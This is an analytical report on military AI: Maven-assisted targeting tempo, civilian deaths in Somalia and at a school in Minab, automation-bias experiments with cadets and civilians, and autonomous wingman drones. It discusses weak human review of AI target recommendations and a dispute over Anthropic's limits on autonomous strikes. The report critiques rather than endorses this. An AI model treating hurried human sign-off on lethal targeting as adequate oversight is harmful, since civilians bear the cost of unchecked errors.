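The best-known claim about Maven is that about 20 people using it could match a targeting cell of some 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported this in a 2024 study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps also had a goal of handling 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes this goal more loosely, as staff sorting 1,000 objects into friend and foe within an hour.

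Put together, the two figures give a sense of how long each approval might take:

time per recommendation = people × working time ÷ number of recommendations

In an hour, twenty people have 72,000 seconds of working time between them, or 72 seconds for each of 1,000 recommendations. If ten check images and the other ten do the legal review, so that two people see every recommendation, each person has 36 seconds per recommendation.

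This is an illustration, because the figures come from different settings. The corps compared its performance in exercises with a real war, and 1,000 an hour was a goal, not a measured result. If the work were instead spread over a day, twenty people each working twelve hours would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, or just under three minutes for each of 5,000.

Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These users are people with access to the system, in many commands and the National Guard, and most of them presumably do not choose targets.

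The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That averages about one every 86 seconds, but each targeting decision could have taken longer, because many people worked at once and planners had been finalising the target list for days. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, says the United States carried out 13,500 strikes over the whole war and that Maven supported almost all of them.

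Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield". Maven probably did help, but its share of the credit is hard to judge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said the opening attack was twice the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, which American forces carried out without such software.

After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported by Newsmax. If Maven could really process 5,000 a day, it could handle at least ten times as many as the military struck, so something else limited the pace, perhaps the supply of missiles and aircraft or the number of targets worth hitting. In that case, staff could have spent longer checking each target without slowing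 the campaign.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published the most direct public attempt to see whether Maven had changed the harm to civilians. Maven had reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the totals, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

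| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153. That rise is suggestive, but with numbers this small, chance could fairly easily produce it.

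The rules for strikes changed in the same period. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Until then, a commander had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes, moved approval out of the White House and let less senior commanders give it. These changes could produce everything in the table without any AI, because more cases would meet the standard for approval and each strike would be somewhat more likely to hit the wrong people.

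The rules were loosened in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, but the study's two-year totals include those nine months in the "before" period. Separating them out would allow a better comparison. If harm per strike jumped in March 2017 and then stayed level, the rules were the likelier cause. If it jumped again in 2018, Maven would be a more plausible cause.

Evidence from later years also points to policy. The United States carried out 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden and 190 since Trump's return, according to Guardian figures cited in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamame?"). Maven stayed in American service throughout, while the number of strikes fell and rose as the president changed. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations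 in four countries linked civilian deaths to the rules for authorising strikes and the amount of harm commanders may accept.

Maven may still have contributed to the rise in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. Looser rules and more detections could also have reinforced each other, because a commander with more freedom to strike can use a longer list of targets. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. But the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes in Somalia used AI, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether Maven had any part in a 2018 strike that killed a woman and a child (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

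The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information in these records from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the last year of the comparison may reflect a change in how researchers collected reports. Several armed forces operate in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that it can be difficult to know whose aircraft carried out an attack.

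The article includes no response from the Pentagon, which generally says that Maven's AI helps people make better decisions faster and has long disputed Airwars' counts. US Africa Command, which runs the strikes in Somalia, accepts that it has killed six civilians there in the whole campaign, while Airwars estimates as many as 170. General Stephen Townsend, who later headed the command, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact" and that the military investigated every allegation in detail, according to Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. The Intercept (2019) obtained some of those internal assessments and found that they raised serious questions about whom the strikes were killing, even where officials had judged a claim "not credible".

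Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is correct for Somalia, but the records from there could not have shown a modest benefit, because looser rules would have hidden it. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise in deaths, and that it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role from enough cases while the Pentagon withholds the information.

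### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March 2026 and had not released its report by late September, when a spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The public account of the findings comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

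American databases still listed the Minab school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, although commercial satellite images showed a wall between the school and the military area by about 2017 and a football field by the following year. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but that the notes were kept in a separate system from the main targeting database. The order for an overwhelming attack then left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

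The officials said some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites people familiar with the review as saying that staff had also used Maven to cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. These accounts do not establish that Maven picked out the school or misread an image of it. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

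A UN fact-finding mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports.

### More time or more targets

Supporters of Maven argue that it gives people more information and more time for judgement. Suppose a targeting officer spends 50 minutes gathering facts about a site and 10 minutes judging them. If software gathers the facts in one minute, she could spend the other 59 minutes judging them, for example by looking for a playground, asking a colleague who knows the town, or waiting for a newer image.

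Some officials have hoped to use AI to protect civilians. Defense One's *Special operators hope AI can reduce civilian deaths in combat* (2024) reports that Christopher Maier, the assistant defense secretary for special operations, said his forces were starting to look at this, partly because preventing civilian harm would be much harder in a large war. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study by the American research organisation CNA, had already identified many possible uses. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the change told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Such checking is probably the best argument for the system, because a program can compare thousands of database entries with recent images, which no staff could do by hand in the days before a war. The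 argument would be more persuasive with figures for how many errors the new check catches and how many it misses.

The officer could instead use the saved time to handle more targets. With gathering down to one minute, she could still spend ten minutes on judgement and handle five targets in the hour instead of one. Commanders face the same choice with an exoskeleton, which can leave a soldier fresher or let him carry more. Before the attack on Iran, commanders had to finalise more than 1,000 targets by a deadline.

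Manson found that people may not keep even the ten minutes. She describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first, came to trust it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Her account covers one man's experience and gives no error rate. If nearly all the targets were sound, accepting them quickly may have done little harm. But the records would look the same whether he had examined every target or none. An army could test whether people are checking targets by occasionally adding a known false one to the queue and counting how often they reject it. Airport security staff face a similar test when software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

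An analyst may also lose the ability to do the job without the machine. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the researchers Jessica Dorsey and Elke Schwarz named this loss of skill and algorithmic bias as their two main concerns. An analyst who only accepts or rejects boxes gets little practice at finding vehicles and so becomes worse at noticing what the software has missed, and automation bias makes this more dangerous.

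The law also requires an attacking force to take precautions to verify its targets and spare civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot excuse a failure to do so by citing a shortage of time that it deliberately created. This applies to any rushed attack, but it matters more with AI because software removes the limit that staff time placed on the number of targets. When each target took hours of staff work to prepare, a commander who wanted 1,000 of them had to wait or find more staff, and some of those people might have noticed the school.

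How the Pentagon uses the saved time therefore depends on its orders and staffing at least as much as on its software. In 2018 Congress required it to set up a centre for protecting civilians in war, and the centre's specialists are the kind of staff who could use the extra time. The Trump administration has tried to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

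### Anthropic's refusal

When the strikes on Iran began, the main language model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government over how the military could use Claude. The company did not allow its use for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 it refused to drop those restrictions.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that the necessary safeguards do not exist. Under this argument, the answer could change if the systems improve. Pentagon officials held that the law should set the limits on how the armed forces use software they have bought, and that suppliers should not add their own. They have a point, since a company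 is not accountable to voters, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when it is needed. But a supplier may know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does.

President Trump called the refusal a "disastrous mistake". He ordered federal employees to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out, NDTV reports. Replacing Claude was complicated because commanders had come to depend on Maven. Newsmax reported that spring that the Pentagon was considering Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements. In May, more than three months before the deadline, GZERO Media described Claude as one of the models in Maven.

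The restriction on automated strikes forbids a machine to strike without a person's approval, but sets no minimum for how long that person must spend reviewing the strike. It would have changed little about how American forces used Maven in Iran, where people approved the strikes. Proposals for an international treaty leave the same gap. According to The Intercept, the definition in the UN talks on autonomous weapons covers only systems that both select a target and strike it, so it would not cover a system like Maven, which finds targets for people to approve.

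## Experiments on how cadets and civilians use machine advice

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every problem and decide when the machine's advice will be wrong, so they can distinguish misplaced trust from justified trust. Records of clicks were not enough to tell whether the artillery targeter who kept accepting Maven's targets trusted the software too much.

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a soldier misses a gunman at a window that his headset did not mark. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

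To measure automation bias and aversion to machine advice, experiments usually have a person give an answer, see the machine's answer, and then keep her own or switch. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one suggests automation bias, and refusing to switch from a wrong answer to a right one suggests aversion. Trials in which the person already agrees with the machine reveal little, because she has no reason to switch. The same behaviour therefore produces a much lower switching rate when researchers divide the number of switches by all trials than when they divide it by disagreements alone.

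### Cadets at West Point

In the largest military-themed experiment of this kind, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

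In May 2025 the same researchers and a West Point colleague gave the task to cadets at the academy, which trains US Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed it in return for a tiny course bonus. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

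Participants had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, which was right about half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

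| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after any advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

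The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The paper's summary tables list higher overall switching rates, 14 and 23 percent, with no explanation for the difference. Neither group treated the algorithm very differently from the human analyst.

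Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 45 percent in both groups. This figure is probably misleading. Its denominator matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those, so neither group could have scored much above 50 percent. The count seems to include everyone who received correct advice and did not switch, many of whom had already given the right answer.

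By a rough estimate from the same totals, the AI's advice probably made civilians less accurate, since they switched to a wrong answer 143 times and to a right one about 78 times. Cadets switched to a wrong answer 20 times and to a right one about 29 times, a difference too small to tell whether the advice helped them.

### What the training changed

Kahn and colleagues suggest that studying military decision-making and having some lessons in AI made the cadets better judges of machine advice, but they say they cannot prove it. Every cadet had been through the academy's programme, so there were no untrained cadets to compare them with. The cadets were also more often men and more often studying science or engineering than the civilians, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were far more common.

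The most important difference between the cadets and the civilians may be skill at the task itself. Civilians got 52 percent right in practice, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to switch when a supposedly well-tested system disagrees, so part of what the study counts as bias was sensible behaviour. The cadets' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. In the same analysis, a person's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which weakens the idea that AI lessons protected the cadets. A much better test would randomly assign cadets to take such a course either before or after the experiment.

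### Advice that people cannot check

People followed bad advice far more often in a task where they had nothing to check it against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. After receiving a robot's advice, the participant made a final identification and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

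The robot's opinions were random, and it had told participants it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67 percent of the time in an online experiment with 423. In the laboratory, participants' accuracy in the rounds where the robot disagreed fell from 72 percent to 54 percent. Participants who changed their answer had been less confident in it (49 out of 100) than those who kept theirs (66).

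These rates are not directly comparable with the cadets' 8 percent, because they count only disagreements and the participants were civilians. But the difference in the tasks probably matters a lot. A cadet who doubted the algorithm could look at the wing tips again, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. Their position was closer to that of an officer reading an AI summary of reports she has no time to open.

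### Fast advice and slow advice

The experiment most relevant to tempo was funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) showed 17 people a drone's view of a dark landscape through virtual reality headsets. Participants had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target, and a coloured aiming mark showed the AI's classification. One version of the AI classified objects immediately and was right 78 percent of the time, while the other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 percent.

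When the AI was right, participants were 87 percent accurate with the fast version and 90 percent accurate with the slow one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50 percent with the fast version and 61 percent with the slow one. Baker and colleagues argue that an instant verdict keeps people from first judging the object themselves, while people who get the verdict later weigh it against a view they have already formed.

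The experiment changed speed and accuracy together, so it cannot fully separate their effects. But if participants noticed that the fast AI was less reliable, they should have been more willing to overrule it. Instead, they followed its errors more, which makes the timing explanation more believable. The evidence is still thin, because each person saw the slow AI make only about 15 mistakes. The paper also describes the test conditions inconsistently, in one place as dark throughout and in another as split between easy and hard blocks.

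The researchers then combined participants' answers in a computer simulation to see how groups would have done. Simulated groups of eight reached the right answer every time when the slow AI was wrong, but their accuracy leveled off at 74 percent when the fast AI was wrong, because so many members had made the same mistake. A second or third reviewer adds little protection if all of them see the machine's answer before looking for themselves. The paper cites 11.7 million simulated decisions, but these reuse the answers of the same 17 people and add no evidence about anyone else.

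### From the laboratory to combat

People in these experiments relied on a machine when they were unsure and could not check it. This result is the most likely to hold in combat, where both conditions are common. Shared errors should also occur in combat wherever several people watch one screen.

The rates in these experiments probably will not carry over to military operations. Each cadet went through ten rounds with advice that was often wrong, whereas an officer may see a thousand good recommendations before a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A good military system could therefore produce more misplaced trust than these experiments did. Experience may instead reduce misplaced trust, because operators who learn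 the results of their decisions can discover a system's weak points. Neither Holbrook's participants nor the cadets in the real rounds received that feedback.

The effects of fear and fatigue are harder to predict. Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, but they were in no danger from the "enemy". In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, which they would not have done if they had trusted the ship's Aegis combat system. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

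### When a team beats its better member

Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 decisions between friend and enemy, and a person working alone is right in 70. The person sees the machine's answer and can overrule it. With only two options, overruling a wrong answer always produces a right one, so:

team score = 90 + machine errors caught − correct answers overruled

If the person and the machine make errors independently, both are right in 63 of 100 cases, only the machine is right in 27, only the person is right in 7, and neither is right in 3. They disagree in 34 cases, and the team's score depends on what the person does in those cases.

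| What the person does | Errors caught | Correct answers overruled | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the machine's answer | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Always insists on her own | 7 | 27 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | 3.5 | 13.5 | 80 |
| Overrules often | 5 | 8 | 87 |
| Overrules rarely and well | 5 | 2 | 93 |
| Chooses perfectly | 7 | 0 | 97 |

The team beats the machine only if more than half of the person's overrulings are correct. Suppose the machine gets 90 of 100 answers right. If the person overrules it three times and is right twice, the team scores 91, even though she missed eight of the ten errors. But because the machine gives nine correct answers for every error, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If she rejects 80 percent of the errors and 20 percent of the correct answers, the score falls to 80.

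The possible gain also depends on whether the person and the machine make the same mistakes. If fog causes all ten of the machine's errors and the person fails in the same fog, she cannot correct any of them, and the team cannot score above 90. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, prove a more general limit for rules that combine two answers according to how confident each side is. Their simple formula for the limit holds only when both sides are close to guessing, so it does not apply to this example. The limit also does not cover discussion that leads to a new answer, which matters for tasks such as planning, where a team that rejects a bad plan still has to find a good one.

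Baker's figures show how hard the test is to pass. Participants were right in 61 percent of the cases where the slow AI was wrong, correcting about 6 of its 10 errors per 100 cases. But they were wrong in almost 10 percent of the cases where it was right, losing about 9 correct answers per 100 cases. Together they scored roughly 87 percent, below the AI's own 90. With the fast AI, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the combined score was 79 percent against the AI's 78. Some of the losses may have been answers that came too late. Even so, participants caught a larger share of the slow AI's errors but added less to its score, because it made fewer errors.

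### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined over 100 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered small. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the same data, teams gained 0.46 where the person was stronger and lost 0.54 where the AI was stronger. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), teams gained in creating content and lost in making decisions, and the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

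In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. They covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the person or AI, whichever did better alone. The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments measure the AI alone. Results also varied widely between tasks, and AI programs found the papers and extracted the data with only small checks by the researchers. But the pattern matches the 2024 result, which suggests that newer AI has not made teaming easier. Both results contradict the general lesson that Robert Work drew from centaur chess.

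They leave room for his other argument, that war keeps producing situations no one has trained a machine on. The person may be the stronger member of the team in those situations, and the 2024 analysis found gains when the person was stronger. The direct evidence is less encouraging. In a 2021 study described in *Confirmation bias*, Liu and colleagues gave people and an AI examples unlike those in the AI's training data, on three difficult tasks, and the teams did no better than the AI alone. A person who is better than the machine in unfamiliar cases can improve the team's results only by recognising those cases when they arise.

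### Remedies and their cost in time

Training is attractive because it takes no time during a fight. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training but do not isolate its effect. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm by moving people from suspicion to overconfidence. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured training improved people's understanding of a robot partner without necessarily improving the team's performance. Practice on cases where the machine fails seems more promising than lectures about AI, though crews would have to repeat it whenever the software changed.

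Evidence that explanations help people use AI advice is mixed. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams improved more over people working alone when the AI explained its answer. They reported no such link for whether teams outperformed the better of the person or the AI alone, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Reading a 40-word explanation also takes about ten seconds at a normal speed, about a seventh of the 72 seconds that the 18th Airborne Corps' goal would allow for each recommendation.

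A forced delay makes people look before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing this for decisions to kill, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced over-reliance. Baker's slow AI had a similar effect with a delay of about a second, but this was around half of the time available. At the corps' pace, a compulsory 30-second look would take over 40 percent of each reviewer's time. Looking first also does not guarantee that people will stick to their own judgment. Holbrook's participants all committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, and most of them still deferred to it when it disagreed.

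Baker and colleagues tried a more unusual remedy, using scalp electrodes to estimate what a participant had seen before the AI's answer swayed her. Adding these signals raised the accuracy of simulated groups of eight from 74 to 82 percent when the fast AI was wrong. The method adds no deliberate pause, but the researchers tuned it to each person's recordings and did not test it live.

Showing the machine's confidence is the only remedy that could save time. Suppose the 90 percent machine marks 20 of its 100 answers as doubtful, and those 20 contain eight of its ten errors. The machine gets only 12 of them right. If the person decides them herself with her usual 70 percent accuracy, she gets 14 right, and the team scores 92. At 30 seconds a case, this takes her ten minutes instead of the 50 needed to check everything. It is also a simple division of labour. Vaccaro and colleagues found in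 2026 that such a division was associated with better team results relative to the stronger member, but they could not show that it caused the better results.

The gain depends on how well the machine's confidence predicts its errors. The cadets responded to a label describing the adviser as well tested, but the experimenters had assigned the label at random, so it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In war, an enemy has good reason to look for a disguise that the software misclassifies with high confidence, because the software would never pass those cases to the person.

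## Uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters

The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that fly beside crewed fighters and carry extra sensors and missiles for them. This is what Robert Work meant by human-machine combat teaming. A CCA keeps flying, searching and manoeuvring even when the pilot who directs it is busy with something else, whereas in the experiments on machine advice, nothing happened until a person had chosen an answer.

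The first two types are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. The prototypes have a Y in front of their names. Both aircraft are supposed to accompany fighters such as the F-35 and take risks that pilots would otherwise face, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

### Who does what

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit. The pilot gave broad directives, and software on the drone turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres the drone flew or whose software it used, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. In general, the pilot chooses the task and the area, while the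 software steers the drone, keeps it at a distance from other aircraft, searches and moves it into position.

Under a separate rule for weapons, CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", and a human operator decides whether to release one, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026). In the same announcement, General Dale White says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are consistent if a person approves each shot and software does the aiming and releasing. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* describes the July 2026 test that way. The software found the target, locked on and worked out an intercept course, a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the missile.

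But White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" does not make clear whether a pilot may approve a whole category of shots in advance. It could also describe the standing order Paul Kaminski imagined, to fire at anything in a sector that does not return a friendly signal. A drone following that order would pick its own targets and would probably count as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

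### One engagement

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A CCA is patrolling ahead of a fighter when an unknown aircraft appears 100 kilometres in front of the CCA. The two are flying towards each other at 250 metres a second each, so the gap shrinks by 500 metres every second. The fighter pilot wants to be able to fire when the gap reaches 50 kilometres, which will take 100 seconds.

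| Decision | Who makes it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Where to search, what to protect and how much risk to accept | Pilot | Minutes, before contact |
| Steering and avoiding collisions | Software | Fractions of a second |
| Tracking the unknown aircraft and moving into a firing position | Software | Seconds |
| Whether the aircraft is hostile and whether to fire | Pilot | Up to 100 seconds |
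| The exact moment of release | Software | About a second |
| Dodging an enemy missile | Software | A few seconds |

Nobody could do the close steering by radio, because with a half-second delay the CCA would travel 125 metres before a correction arrived. The decision to fire allows more time. If the software needs 20 seconds to establish a reliable track and 10 to line up the shot, the pilot still has 70 seconds to check the identification or ask a controller about airliners nearby, although she also has to fly her own aircraft.

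Against a stealthier opponent, the pilot may have no time to decide. If the CCA first detects the enemy aircraft at 60 kilometres, the enemy reaches the 50-kilometre mark in 20 seconds, and tracking takes all of that time. Firing later increases the risk from the enemy's missiles, which puts pressure on her to give permission in advance.

### From simulated dogfights to a real target

In August 2020 DARPA held a tournament of simulated dogfights between programs from eight teams. The winner, written by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none. The conditions suited the software, which received its opponent's exact position and speed at every moment. No real sensor provides this. The fights were at close range with guns only, which is rare in modern air combat. Heron's program won by flying almost head-on at its opponent and firing, a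 manoeuvre that is harmless in a simulator but forbidden by training rules because real aircraft might collide. The result was good evidence that software could outfly a person when it had exact information about its opponent's position and speed.

DARPA then moved such programs into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for experiments. In 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI to replace*. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Frank Kendall, by then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. The ride showed that Kendall trusted the aircraft, but it did not test how well the software fights.

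A safety pilot sits in the X-62A on every flight and can take over. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier flights usually relied on simulated sensor data, because real data is noisy and incomplete, and that a target might exist only as a file. This was a sensible way to isolate one engineering problem at a time, but it meant that the software had not yet had to find its opponent.

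In April 2026, the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that follows another aircraft's heat without sending out a radar signal, and an AI program used the data to fly into an intercept position. It completed 27 intercepts of a real T-38 training jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). This is an advance on 2020. However, Lockheed Martin made both the sensor and the AI program, and its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or how often the safety pilot stepped in. The second figure would be especially useful because a CCA has nobody on board to take over.

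### Flight tests and orders

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A that October. Each took less than 18 months from contract to first flight, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026). 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026) reports that a YFQ-42A crashed in early 2026 and that flight tests of General Atomics' aircraft paused and later resumed. In June the Air Force ordered both types into production, four months ahead of schedule. It did not disclose the contracts' value or how many aircraft they cover.

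The first missile test came a month after the order. A YFQ-44A flying over the Mojave Desert fired an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a digital target (Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November, also at a digital target (Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*). It launched the missile from an internal bay, which helps a drone stay hard to see on radar. Turkey and Australia have fired missiles from comparable drones, according to Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*.

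These tests covered different parts of the job, but in them no fighter pilot authorised a shot at a real aircraft that a CCA had found. The X-62A followed a real aircraft but fired nothing. The CCAs fired real missiles at simulated targets, and the F-22 pilot directed a CCA through simulated combat. D'Urso (2026) reports in *FQ-42 Vengeance CCA Flies Alongside F-35 Lightning II and F-15E Strike Eagle* that an FQ-42 flew with an F-35A and an F-15E in September to prepare for control from crewed aircraft. At the end of November, Rogoway still listed cockpit control among the problems the Air Force was working on.

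The Air Force's plans grew during these tests. In June 2026 its secretary, Troy Meink, spoke of buying more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade. By September he wanted at least 500 by 2032, towards an eventual fleet of about 1,000. For fiscal 2027 the service asked for $996.5 million to begin buying CCAs and about $1.37 billion for further development. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* reported that Congress had not yet approved the money that autumn.

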